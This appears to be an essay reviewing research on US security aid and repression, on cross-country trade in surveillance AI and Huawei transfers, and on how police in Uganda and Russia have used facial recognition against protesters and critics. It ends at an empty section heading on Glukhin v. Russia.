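Most studies treat all military aid as one category or look at a single programme. In *Building Partner Capacity*, Sullivan, Rincon Alvarez and Marx (2024) separate American security aid by type. Their dataset covers over $340 billion given to at least 179 countries between 2000 and 2019, excluding classified programmes. They count about $178 billion as lethal aid, which includes weapons, supplies, combat training and the building of whole units. Another $20 billion or so is nonlethal aid, which includes officer education, reform of defence institutions, humanitarian work and efforts to stop weapons spreading. They could not determine the type of another $79 billion.

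They then compared the amount of aid a country received over the previous five years with its record on rights and terrorism. They controlled for its earlier record, wealth, population, recent conflicts and alliance with the United States, among other things, and excluded Iraq and Afghanistan as extreme cases. Nonlethal aid had no statistically significant relationship with anything they measured. Lethal aid was associated with less freedom, more abuse and more terrorism. The table shows the models' predictions for a country that is typical in other respects.

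| Outcome | No lethal aid | Median (about $27,500) | Maximum (almost $9.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of assembly and association (0 to 2, higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Freedom from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment (0 to 8, higher is better) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Political terror (1 to 5, higher is worse) | 2.40 | 2.60 | 2.94 |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
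| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The middle column should make us suspicious, because going from no aid to $27,500 is associated with about a third as much damage as $9.4 billion is. Part of the reason is that the models measure aid on a logarithmic scale, where the first few thousand dollars count for a lot. But the pattern also suggests that countries receiving any lethal aid tended to have security problems already, which would explain the bad outcomes even if the aid didn't cause them. The researchers write that "we cannot make any claims about causality in these models" and describe the analysis as preliminary.

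They also cite *Military Aid and Human Rights* (Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell, 2017), which points in another direction. It examined atrocities, meaning deliberate lethal violence against noncombatants, by state forces during internal conflicts. Countries that received more American security aid in total had fewer civilian deaths. But some individual programmes were associated with more atrocities, including the Combating Terrorism Fellowship Program, which trains foreign officers.

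That fellowship programme is the closest thing in these studies to a test of aid given explicitly for counterterrorism. According to the dataset, it spent $413 million across 181 countries between 2003 and 2019, or about $2.3 million per country over 17 years. So little money seems unlikely to have caused many massacres. It seems likelier that Washington offered more places to countries whose wars were getting worse, though the courses may have changed how officers fought. When many programmes are tested separately, one or two are also likely to look harmful by chance. The encouraging result for total aid could also reflect where donors chose to send it, since they may avoid the governments that kill the most civilians.

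Jesse Savage and Jonathan Caverley studied officers who trained under the same fellowship programme and a larger one, International Military Education and Training (IMET), and concluded that American training sharply increases the chance of a coup attempt. Theodore McLauchlin and colleagues later used data on all the training programmes and found the link only for IMET. Neither result suggests that training protects the incumbent, and some of it may do the opposite, much as Svolik's argument about armies would lead us to expect.

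A later study, Sullivan's *Lethal aid and human security* (2023), suggests that the effects of aid depend on the recipient's institutions. It covers low- and middle-income countries from 2002 to 2019 and uses methods meant to account for how donors choose recipients. According to Utrecht University's summary, lethal aid increased killings by security forces where institutions could not restrain the executive. Nonlethal aid reduced them, but only where institutions were effective. Where a government had split its internal security among several forces, every type of aid led to more violence against civilians. Rulers often split their forces to protect themselves from coups, so those who fear their own officers may be among the most dangerous to equip.

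This conflicts with *Arming the Peace*, which found that limits on the executive made no difference. The two studies cover different periods and countries, and use different measures. The later study fits better with the idea that courts and legislatures can prevent misuse, but I wouldn't call that question settled.

### Do real threats explain the repression?

Defenders of security aid reply that recipients face real enemies. Terrorism attracts aid and also makes police and soldiers more violent, so aid and state violence would appear together even if the aid did nothing. The studies try to control for this using earlier violence and recent conflicts, but these are only rough measures of what a government knows about the threats it faces. I think this makes the size of the estimates unreliable.

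It is much less convincing as an explanation of who the victims are. Human Rights Watch's *Security Cooperation with Niger Overlooks Rights Violations* (2026) reports that insurgents linked to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda often attack soldiers and civilians in Niger, and that the United States provides nonlethal aid. Niger's army seized power in 2023 and has since cracked down on the opposition, independent media and civil society groups. It is still detaining the president it overthrew, Mohamed Bazoum, and the human rights defender Moussa Tiangari. An insurgency near the borders with Mali and Burkina Faso does not explain their detention. A country-wide score can't distinguish abuse of suspected insurgents from abuse of political opponents, because torturing a member of either group lowers it equally.

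Niger's case doesn't show that American aid caused any of this, and the junta could presumably have arrested both men without it. Human Rights Watch asks for safeguards so that aid does not make future abuses easier.

Some defenders go further and argue that even a corrupt, abusive government is better than collapse or a takeover by extremists. Sullivan calls this shortsighted in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, because repression feeds extremism. In Kenya, she writes, harsh measures against Somali immigrants and Kenyans of Somali descent drove young Muslims to join groups such as al-Shabaab. She also argues that aid helps Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, stay in office. The United States and other Western donors give Uganda $2 billion a year in economic and military aid. This lets him reward generals with big budgets and high-tech equipment, and the security forces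 help him intimidate the opposition.

Even if repression feeds extremism, cutting off aid may not reduce repression, because the ruler may find another supplier. Donors usually compromise by attaching conditions to their aid. American law restricts lethal aid for units that have committed gross human rights violations, and requires human rights training as part of Pentagon assistance. Iraqi counterterrorism units that once took part in abuses improved their reputation after long training of this kind. As of 2019, however, officials said they had not evaluated whether such training changes how recipients behave.

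### How well weapons stand in for surveillance

Part of the reasoning about weapons also applies to surveillance equipment. It too can make repression easier, and a ruler can give a loyal general a new command centre as easily as helicopters. If governments often use rifles against their opponents, they probably sometimes misuse cameras as well.

The eight-point index in the table is poorly suited to measuring the effects of surveillance technology. Xu's theory predicts that better surveillance leads to more arrests of organisers and perhaps less violence against crowds. The index adds scores of up to two points each for torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. If a police force with new cameras killed fewer people and jailed more, one score might rise by a point while another fell by a point, leaving the total unchanged. Ordinary spying on the opposition, without an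 arrest, would not affect the index at all. The measure of freedom of assembly is more relevant here.

The aid data have the same gap. In the American dataset, equipment for police, help with criminal investigation and border security advice mostly fall under law enforcement. That category received $5.8 billion, about 2% of the aid to named countries, and the models exclude it. Some surveillance equipment is probably in other categories or in the $79 billion that nobody could categorise, and classified programmes do not appear. So we can conclude almost nothing about surveillance aid from the finding that nonlethal aid does no measurable harm.

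Safeguards designed for weapons may not work for surveillance technology. A donor can refuse to arm a particular battalion and can sometimes check where the rifles went, but a database is easy to copy, and an agency with a clean record can search it for another agency that the donor would have refused to fund.

No published study appears to measure the effects of surveillance equipment given to governments specifically as counterterrorism aid. *With Aid programmes in crisis, we risk more global surveillance*, by the campaign group Privacy International, forecasts that such aid may grow as the United States, Britain and France cut their aid budgets, because governments consider surveillance aid to be in their national interest. That possibility makes the lack of research more worrying. The closest research is by Carter and Carter, who isolate transfers of technology that can be used for surveillance,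 but they study Huawei's deals, most of which had little to do with terrorism.

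## Cross-country statistics on who buys surveillance technology and what follows

Few studies examine surveillance technology directly and across many countries. Some show which governments have or buy it, and others estimate what changes afterwards. All depend on what companies and governments choose to make public.

### Counting the governments that have it

Feldstein counted at least 75 countries using AI surveillance in his 2019 index, which he presented as one of the first attempts at a global count. He built it from about 1,300 public sources, with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. His update, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, covers 179 countries and draws mostly on sources from 2017 onwards. In *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022), he reports that the total had risen to 97 countries. V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to score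 countries' political institutions, classed 52 of the 97 as democracies.

The share of countries with AI surveillance technology rose from 43% to 54% in about three years. Some of that rise may come from a longer search, or from a broader definition, since Feldstein's later description of the index includes automatic monitoring of social media. The index shows that dictatorships are not the only buyers of AI surveillance, but it records only whether a tool is present, so it cannot show who buys the most or why.

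### A record of individual deals

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) turned Feldstein's sources into a list of international sales. Software extracted the exporting and importing countries, the year and the company, and research assistants checked each entry. Only 313 of the 1,300 sources described a trade deal. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in Feldstein's report and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, and kept the 1,488 that involved the world's 100 largest economies.

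China sold 238 of these to 83 countries, and the United States sold 211 to 57. China was the biggest exporter but made up only 16% of the trade.

The deals in the data vary in kind. The buyer may be a private company, because such companies often buy on a government's behalf. Beraja, Kao and colleagues called the technology "facial recognition AI" in a 2023 version of the paper and "surveillance AI" in the 2025 version, which has the same title and the same number of deals. The newer name fits better, since one of the examples is an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize a drug smuggler's assets, which doesn't sound like facial recognition. The economists could find a price for only about 5% of the deals, so the data mostly show how often countries bought the technology, rather than how much they spent. They repeated the main tests on smart city deals alone and got similar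 results.

### Which governments import more

Mature democracies, as classified by the standard Polity scale, averaged 18.2 deals each. This was more than twice the average of 8.5 for other countries, a group that included weak democracies as well as autocracies. The pattern reversed only for purchases from China, where mature democracies averaged 1.6 deals and the others 2.2.

Mature democracies are also richer and trade more in general. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products, and controlled for distance and the size of each economy. An autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a mature democracy to buy one of the other technologies from any given exporter. For surveillance AI, the gap was only 0.5 points. So when Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and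 weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, they mean relative to these countries' imports of other advanced technologies. These countries are about as likely to buy surveillance AI as a mature democracy with an economy of similar size.

The bias is much clearer in China's exports. Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after the same comparison with other technologies. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such bias.

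The data do not show why these governments choose China. Chinese products may suit them better or cost less, or the Chinese government may subsidise the sales, but the economists could not test either idea. They could partly test whether American companies had left the market. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had restricted such sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. China's exports already showed a bias in deals made before 2018, though a somewhat smaller one of 17 points, so the American restrictions probably don't account for it. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy.

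The economists also tried 167 other characteristics of the importing countries in place of regime type. Few predicted purchases from China as strongly as regime type did, though a large labour force and high energy production were also good predictors.

### Buying in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues used an event study to test whether unrest prompts governments to buy surveillance technology. An event study lines up countries around an event and follows an outcome before and after it. They compared each country with itself to see whether it was more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year with more unrest than usual, and they removed the effects of changes that affected every country at once, such as a fall in the price of cameras. They used the year before the unrest as a baseline, and also looked at the year before that and the two years afterwards.

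Among autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7.3 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal in the same year. The estimate was 9.7 points after controlling for each country's own trend, total trade and the size of its economy. For smart city deals alone, it was between 4.0 and 5.6 points. Imports stayed close to their usual level two years before the unrest and in the two years after it.

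Because purchases were flat before the unrest, it is less likely that they were part of a long-planned police expansion or that the cameras themselves provoked the protests. The economists found that imports of Chinese arms also rose in the year of the unrest. They found no such rise in other advanced technology, in Chinese construction projects, in surveillance AI from the United States or among mature democracies. This fits Xu's prediction that dictatorships buy surveillance when unrest threatens, and it matches the economists' findings about local governments inside China.

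However, the estimate is fragile. In the simplest version of the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 15 points. Beraja and colleagues (2023) reported that result as significant only at the 10% level, although it is significant at the usual 5% level after they control for trade.

The measure of unrest is also loose. It comes from GDELT, a database that uses software to classify events in news reports, and it counts twelve broad kinds of event, including protests, investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval. One sample headline is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who had planned protests. Since that is repression, a year of high "unrest" may partly be a year of crackdown. In that case, governments would be buying cameras during crackdowns already under way.

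Publicity may also explain some of the pattern. The data come from announcements and press coverage, and a government facing protests has a reason to advertise its new cameras. Carter and Carter describe how, in February 2017, during a crisis in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, the government's main newspaper announced a contract with Huawei on its front page. The contract covered 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices and nine command centres. If governments publicise such deals more in troubled years, the data will show more deals in those years even if the number of purchases has not changed.

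Governments seem to buy surveillance technology when they already have a reason to repress, whether unrest or a crackdown comes first, so selection is a real problem in these comparisons.

### Imports, elections and regime change

The economists also checked whether elections got worse in countries that bought surveillance technology during years of unrest. The NELDA dataset records, for example, whether the opposition could run and whether the government harassed it. The economists combined these indicators into one score and measured how it changed between 2005–2007 and about 2020.

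Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, importing one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance technology in years of high unrest was associated with a 0.56 fall in the score. This is a large fall, nearly one standard deviation of the score among such countries (about 0.6). Mature democracies that bought the same technology saw no clear decline.

Beraja and colleagues think rulers seeking more control may buy surveillance technology and undermine elections at the same time, so they do not conclude that the imports damaged the elections. Their result for American exports supports this explanation. Imports from the United States during unrest were associated with a fall of 0.67, an estimate less precise than the one for Chinese imports but no smaller, so the association does not seem to depend on buying from China.

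Riots and protests after an election directly lower a country's score for election quality, and unrest also determines which imports the test counts. The result barely changed when the economists controlled for each country's total unrest, which is reassuring, but leaving those items out of the score would make the test cleaner.

In the same study, one of the 21 countries that imported an above-median amount of surveillance technology during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are small. If six transitions were spread at random among the 44 countries, the group of 21 would get one or none about 11% of the time. A country can also stay undemocratic while one dictator replaces another, so this is at most a hint that the technology helps incumbents.

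### What Huawei supplied, and to whom

Carter and Carter study what happens after delivery. Their data come from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, and cover 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017.

Most of the money went to telephone and internet networks rather than cameras. Communications made up 90% of the total value, and energy projects made up most of the rest. The median transfer was worth $1.2 million, but Indonesia alone received $391 million, including a $300 million credit to its state-owned phone company in 2009. Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies, was the fourth-largest recipient. Democracies received about 55% of the total value, but when Indonesia is excluded, autocracies received nearly 70%.

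The apparent preference for dictators in that 70% figure disappeared once Carter and Carter controlled for population, income, Chinese aid and several other factors. Huawei's equipment can be up to 30% cheaper than its competitors', which would appeal to poor countries whether or not they are dictatorships.

The Huawei finding seems to contradict the trade study, in which China's surveillance exports lean towards autocracies. The main reason is probably that the products differ. Almost every government wants a phone network, while a government that fears protest may have a special reason to want facial recognition. Carter and Carter also measure the value of Huawei's transfers, while Beraja and colleagues look at whether any Chinese company sold a country surveillance AI, compared with other technologies. Finally, the trade study groups weak democracies with autocracies, whereas the Huawei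 study has a lower threshold for democracy, so some countries may count as autocracies in the first and democracies in the second.

Their findings on instability are also compatible. Coup attempts did not predict Huawei transfers the following year, but coup attempts and protests are different kinds of instability. The Huawei data don't support the idea, drawn from Svolik's work, that rulers buy surveillance after a coup attempt, though phone networks are a poor test of it.

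### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Recipients of Huawei equipment were larger and poorer than other countries, so Carter and Carter used generalised synthetic control, which estimates how each recipient would have changed without the transfer. They ran it separately for autocracies and democracies, so that it compared autocratic recipients only with autocracies that received nothing from Huawei.

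The method first finds patterns over time shared by countries without transfers, such as a general rise in internet censorship. It then measures how strongly each recipient followed those patterns, using at least five years of data from before its transfer. Finally, it projects the recipient's path forward and subtracts that projection from what actually happened.

Suppose censorship scores in autocracies without Huawei equipment rose by 0.1 a year, and one future recipient's score rose by 0.15 a year. The recipient follows the shared pattern one and a half times as strongly as the others. If the other countries' scores rise by another 0.3 over the three years after the transfer, we would expect the recipient's score to rise by 0.45. If it rises by 0.85, the estimated effect of the transfer is 0.4.

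The actual procedure can track several shared patterns at once. Carter and Carter also controlled for protests, repression, coup attempts, presidential elections, income and access to electricity. They counted a country as a recipient from the year of its first transfer above a threshold value, and repeated the analysis with five thresholds between $250,000 and $10 million.

The study's four outcomes, all scored by V-Dem's experts, are how often the government blocks political websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political posts on social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for such posts.

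### Results in autocracies and democracies

The table shows the estimated change in each score at three of the five values. Positive numbers mean more repression. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Autocracies, $250,000 or more | Autocracies, $1 million or more | Autocracies, $10 million or more | Democracies, $250,000 or more | Democracies, $1 million or more | Democracies, $10 million or more |
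|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.279* | 0.399* | 0.481* | 0.140* | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.317* | 0.433* | 0.473* | −0.117 | −0.125 | −0.131 |
| Social media monitoring | 0.275* | 0.395* | 0.419 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.241 |
| Arrests for online content | 0.194* | 0.207* | 0.131 | −0.093 | −0.180 | −0.248 |

These scores have no natural unit, so Carter and Carter compare the effects of transfers with the average gap between autocracies and democracies. The average filtering score is 0.94 in autocracies, almost exactly Uganda's score in 2021, and −1.28 in democracies, close to the scores of Canada, France and Germany, which makes a gap of 2.22. For an autocracy, a transfer of at least $250,000 raises filtering by 0.279, or about 13% of the gap. The figure is 18% for transfers of at least $1 million and 22% for those of at least $10 million.

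Carter and Carter estimate the effect on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20% to 25% of the gap, and the effect on arrests at about 10%, though for filtering only the largest transfers reach 20%. But these are averages over all the years since the transfer, and the effects usually take a year or two to appear. Ten years after the transfer, the increase is nearly 25% of the gap for filtering, about 35% for shutdowns, nearly 20% for monitoring and about 11% for arrests.

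These effects are moderate, and most of the difference between autocracies and democracies has other causes. Larger transfers of Huawei equipment mostly went with larger increases, as we would expect if the equipment had an effect. For arrests, however, the estimate for the largest transfers is smaller and no longer statistically significant. This may be chance, because only 19 countries, autocracies and democracies together, received that much.

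The results for democracies are harder to interpret. Filtering rose by a statistically significant 0.140, about 6% of the gap, after transfers of at least $250,000. Carter and Carter nonetheless report no clear or consistent effect in democracies and describe the effects as just 3% of the gap, although the filtering estimates range from 3% to 6%.

There is good reason for their caution. They ran 20 tests on democracies and found one result significant at the 5% level, which is the number expected on average if there were no real effects. The estimates also point in different directions, with filtering and monitoring up and shutdowns and arrests down.

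In democracies, however, the estimated increases in social media monitoring lie between 0.186 and 0.241, which is half or more of the corresponding increases in autocracies. These estimates are too imprecise to be statistically significant, so they don't show that monitoring stayed the same. For transfers of at least $1 million, the estimates for autocracies and democracies differ by 0.192, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The study therefore doesn't establish that monitoring responds differently in democracies and autocracies. It does establish a difference for shutdowns, where the gap is far larger than chance would explain.

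An average effect also reveals little about how often governments misuse the equipment. If 20 autocracies received it, an average increase of 0.4 could mean that all 20 tightened control a little, or that four raised their scores by 2.0 and the other 16 had no change. Anyone deciding whether to sell to a particular government, or estimating a rate of diversion, would want to know which.

### How far to trust the estimates

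The method handles some forms of the selection problem well. If recipients were always more repressive, or were already becoming so, the projection would include this. Carter and Carter tested it by hiding some of the years before each transfer and predicting them, and the predictions matched what had happened. The results were also broadly similar when they used other statistical methods, separated autocracies from democracies in different ways, and varied the minimum years of earlier data from three to eight.

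A sudden change of plan is harder to account for. If a president ordered a crackdown and new network equipment in the same month, the method would attribute the arrests to Huawei. This is a plausible concern because the trade study found that purchases of surveillance AI cluster in years of unrest. Controlling for the number of protests helps only if the president's decision closely tracked that number.

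The outcomes depend on experts' judgement, and an expert who reads that Huawei has arrived may assume that surveillance has increased. Carter and Carter reasoned that such experts would also react to other signs of a Chinese presence, but they found no similar effects from Chinese aid, weapons or official finance. Their Huawei results were also similar when they used internet freedom scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedoms, although these scores cover fewer countries and years. Both checks are useful, but neither is decisive. Huawei has attracted far more press attention over spying than Chinese road-building has, so experts could suspect Huawei's customers in particular, and Freedom House's scores also involve judgement.

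Secrecy is another problem. Huawei's contracts often forbid governments from disclosing them, so some countries in the comparison group probably received equipment secretly. Carter and Carter argue that this makes the two groups look more alike, so the true effects may be larger than their estimates. That is right if secret contracts are spread evenly. But if journalists and researchers look hardest for contracts in countries where repression is getting worse, the known recipients will be unusually repressive, and the estimates will be too high.

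For questions about AI, the study's biggest limit is that phone networks, cameras and computer courses all count as transfers, and Carter and Carter could distinguish them only by price. They acknowledge that a safe city system is more likely to be misused than IT training for students. Networks can also support censorship. Researchers have found Huawei devices for inspecting internet traffic in 72 countries, and evidence that at least 18 of those countries used them to censor the internet. But none of the study's four outcomes would capture police using facial recognition to identify people at a march, so the results provide evidence about control of the internet and very little about cameras.

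The result doesn't seem to arise only because a new network gives a government more to monitor and censor, whoever builds it. Carter and Carter found that none of three measures of telephone and internet access was associated with more digital repression. They also found no sign that Huawei equipment sets off protests, which governments then repress. The study doesn't show that Huawei is worse than other suppliers, because it has no comparable record of purchases from them. A country in the comparison group may have bought filtering equipment from a Canadian company, as Pakistan did.

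The data also end in 2017, before much of the spread of AI surveillance. Most of the sources in Feldstein's updated index date from that year or later, and facial recognition improved greatly at about the same time. Carter and Carter suggest that the effects may have changed after 2013, when China launched its Belt and Road programme of investment abroad. Estimates based on older equipment could understate what current systems do, or overstate it if opponents have learned to avoid surveillance. Carter and Carter have published their data, so other researchers can test many of these points.

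### Which safeguards went with less misuse

Some elected governments have used Huawei equipment against their critics, so the average for democracies may hide large differences between them. In Zambia, under President Edward Lungu, security forces used it to intercept journalists' messages, follow their movements and arrest them. Uganda also used Huawei's help against an opposition leader, though Carter and Carter treat it as an autocracy.

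Carter and Carter tested whether the effect of transfers varied with particular features of a democracy. An active civil society, the rule of law and free media were each associated with less digital repression. Where safeguards were weak, governments that received the equipment were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media than to block websites or arrest people for what they posted.

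Carter and Carter think weakly constrained governments favour monitoring because it is less visible than an arrest. That fits the earlier point that voters and courts can only restrain what they find out about. It also helps to explain why the monitoring estimates for democracies look the least reassuring. Internet shutdowns need another explanation, because everybody notices them. Carter and Carter suggest that the taboo against shutdowns is weakening, and note that in many years India, the world's largest democracy, has imposed more of them than any other country.

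The researchers present this analysis as preliminary. Their main method cannot test how an effect varies between countries, so they used a simpler one that is more vulnerable to the selection problem. Countries with good courts also tend to have free newspapers and active campaign groups, so it is hard to tell which of the three changes the effect, and the researchers do not try to rank them.

Their account of Costa Rica suggests the three work together. In 2018 President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other parts of the government. He later said it was meant to improve policy. In 2020 prosecutors raided the president's offices, the legislature held hearings, senior officials resigned and Alvarado closed the unit. By the end of 2021 his approval rating was 12%, though voters may have had other reasons to dislike him. The case concerns government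 databases rather than Huawei equipment, so it shows how safeguards can respond to surveillance in general. Even in Costa Rica, the unit operated for more than a year before the raid.

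## City cameras and facial recognition in five countries

Individual cases can show how police get from a camera on a lamp post to an arrest, and what might stop them, in a way that averages across countries cannot. Because Uganda, Russia, India, Britain and Costa Rica have very different institutions, this section covers the same four questions for each: what purpose the government gave, what its system could do, who first documented its use on opponents, and what held the government back.

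### Uganda

In 2019 cameras began to appear at street corners in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Huawei supplied the system for $126 million, and police said it would cut violent crime, according to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of the opposition Forum for Democratic Change, called it "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019).

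That same week, The Wall Street Journal (2019) reported that Huawei technicians had helped two African governments spy on their political opponents. In Uganda the target was Robert Kyagulanyi, a pop star turned opposition politician who performs as Bobi Wine. Security officials said that in 2018 the technicians helped intelligence officers get into his encrypted messages. Police then swarmed a concert where opposition figures had planned a surprise appearance.

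Huawei and the governments of Uganda and Zambia, the other country in the story, vigorously denied it, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019). The newspaper's main sources were senior security officials who had worked directly with the Huawei employees. They were in a position to know, and the story embarrassed their own services, but it rests largely on their word. Zambia's ruling party had boasted on Facebook of similar help from Huawei in tracking down bloggers, which makes the story easier to believe. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) notes that the investigation found no evidence of spying for Beijing.

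This episode involved phones, though people often cite it as an abuse of Kampala's cameras. The first documented use of the cameras on opponents came two years later. On 18 November 2020, two months before an election, police arrested Kyagulanyi on his way to a rally. They accused him of breaking Covid rules, a charge that Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice* (2021) calls a pretext. Protests broke out in Kampala and elsewhere, and security forces killed 54 people.

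Police then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 people they had arrested, according to a Quartz Africa report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It is unclear how many they found this way. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*, which relies on the same report, overstates the claim by saying police used the cameras to track down all 836. The police also had a reason to exaggerate, since they had to justify an expensive system and may have wanted protesters to believe they would be found.

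This looks like diversion, judging by who the targets were and what they had done, because the crowds were protesting against the arrest of a presidential candidate. Some of those arrested may have been rioters, though, and the police would presumably call finding them crime-fighting.

It is much less clear whether the cameras mattered. Security forces willing to shoot dozens of people could have made hundreds of arrests without them, and they still rely on force. Between mid-June and mid-July 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026), security forces unlawfully seized at least five critics of President Yoweri Museveni and his son, who commands the armed forces. Soldiers also besieged the country's largest independent media company until it stopped operating.

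Very little has restrained the use of the cameras. In October 2026, two senior officials told members of parliament that the camera network, now nationwide, had improved the fight against crime (Kimathi 2026, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*). The hearing was about a $257 million contract for digital number plates that the authorities can trace. Parliament was asking about the contract, but no law governs who may look at the data, according to Kisakye (2026) in *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there’s no law*.

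### Russia

Russia began introducing a federal programme called Safe City in most of its regions in 2015 and 2016. In April 2017, a government decree on transport security required the most sensitive metro stations to have video systems that could identify "target persons", and gave the police and the Federal Security Service access to the data. By that September, more than 3,000 street cameras in Moscow had live facial recognition. During the 2018 football World Cup in Russia, police used about 500 cameras with facial recognition to detain about 180 people.

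The network then grew quickly, although sources disagree about how much of it recognises faces. The European Court of Human Rights found that all of Moscow's cameras, about 175,000 at the time, had live facial recognition by September 2020. *Surveillance of the population*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a 2024 report that put the total at around 230,000 cameras and the share with facial recognition at one third, which would be more than 70,000.

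These cameras do catch criminals. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2021) cites official figures that the metro system detected 221 people on a list of wanted suspects in July 2021. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that facial recognition had identified more than 30,000 offenders and that car theft, robbery and burglary had fallen dozens-fold, though he gave the police most of the credit. The state broadcaster's Vesti.ru reported this in *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. He was leading the ruling party's election list at the time, so the figures deserve some scepticism.

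### Arrests after protests in Moscow

On 21 April 2021 people in Moscow rallied for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Police did not use violence and made few arrests that day. Over the following days they came to people's homes, workplaces and university classes.

OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project that gives legal help to protesters, describes these arrests in *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022). It counted at least 454 detentions after protests in 2021, 363 of them after the April rally. It counted 219 in 2018, usually one or two people per protest.

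The rise doesn't prove that facial recognition was responsible, because 2021 was also a year of large protests. The kind of people police detained is better evidence. Before 2021, the people police detained after a protest were usually public figures, journalists and well-known activists whom officers could recognise by sight. After the April rally, 164 people told OVD-Info that police or courts had mentioned photographs or video of them as evidence. Only 37 of them had been detained at protests before, so a person or a system must have matched unfamiliar faces to names.

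Police rarely admitted in writing how they had identified protesters. OVD-Info found only six court rulings on protest cases that year that mentioned anything like facial recognition, and in four of them the defence had raised it. Another case file showed a video frame beside an official photograph, with the similarity given as 77.87%, even though the man in the video was wearing a medical mask. Police often took the comparison photograph from a passport, sometimes one that was no longer valid. OVD-Info suggests that they preferred not to document their use of the technology because Russian law on it was unclear.

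Very few protesters faced this. More than 180 cases reached Moscow's courts in the week after the April rally. Officials said about 6,000 people had attended, so the cases equaled about 3% of the crowd, or less if officials undercounted it. Xu's theory predicts a small number of targeted arrests and little violence against the crowd, which is close to what happened. By a measure of police brutality, that day might have counted as an improvement.

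### Arrests before protests in Moscow

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began using the cameras to prevent protests. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) draws on more than 2,000 court cases and on interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in the Moscow metro. All but one of the 29 said they understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them.

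Russian police put people on a wanted list, in some cases because a court had punished them for an earlier protest. When a listed person enters the metro on a public holiday or another day when the authorities expect trouble, facial recognition software finds a match and officers approach them. Alexander Zharov, an activist with earlier protest convictions, was stopped this way on 9 May, 12 June and 22 August 2022. When police detained Sergei Pinchuk, a courier who had once stood alone outside the Kremlin with an anti-war sign, they had a device showing about ten pictures of him, all apparently from metro cameras on different dates. Both men have since left Russia. Opponents who emigrate can't organise protests at home, and arrest counts don't record their departure.

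The software also flagged people who had done nothing of the sort. Police stopped Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist for an independent outlet, on 12 June 2022 and held him for several hours. He told the International Press Institute that he had no criminal record and hadn't been to any recent protests. According to IPI's *Russia*, the officers didn't know why they were detaining him.

OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reports at least 595 cases known by August 2023 in which the authorities had used facial recognition on dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions. Taken at face value, this figure and Sobyanin's 30,000 offenders suggest that dissenters were about 2% of the people the system caught, though the figures cover different periods and some dissenters may be in both. Police may have used the cameras mostly for ordinary police work, but the cameras were still a serious problem for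 anybody who wanted to protest.

Moscow's metro also lets passengers pay with their faces through Face Pay, which opened in October 2021 and links a passenger's photograph to a bank card and a metro card. Several other cities have since adopted it. Police were already using the metro's cameras to find a protester in 2019, and they could already compare faces with passport photographs. These dates don't quite fit the account in a study summarised by Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, which treats Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, as a payment system that the police took over. Face Pay may give the authorities better pictures and make people more used to the cameras, but the arrests of protesters did not depend on it.

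The targets have since broadened. Police detained several people who had attended Navalny's funeral in March 2024, reportedly after identifying them from camera footage or online video. In August 2025 about 50,000 cameras in St Petersburg reportedly had software meant to recognise ethnicity, which the city wanted to use to monitor gatherings of immigrants. In 2026, according to Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*, the interior ministry reported detaining about 140 foreigners in a Moscow metro raid with the help of what it called the newest technology.

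### The ruling in Glukhin v. Russia

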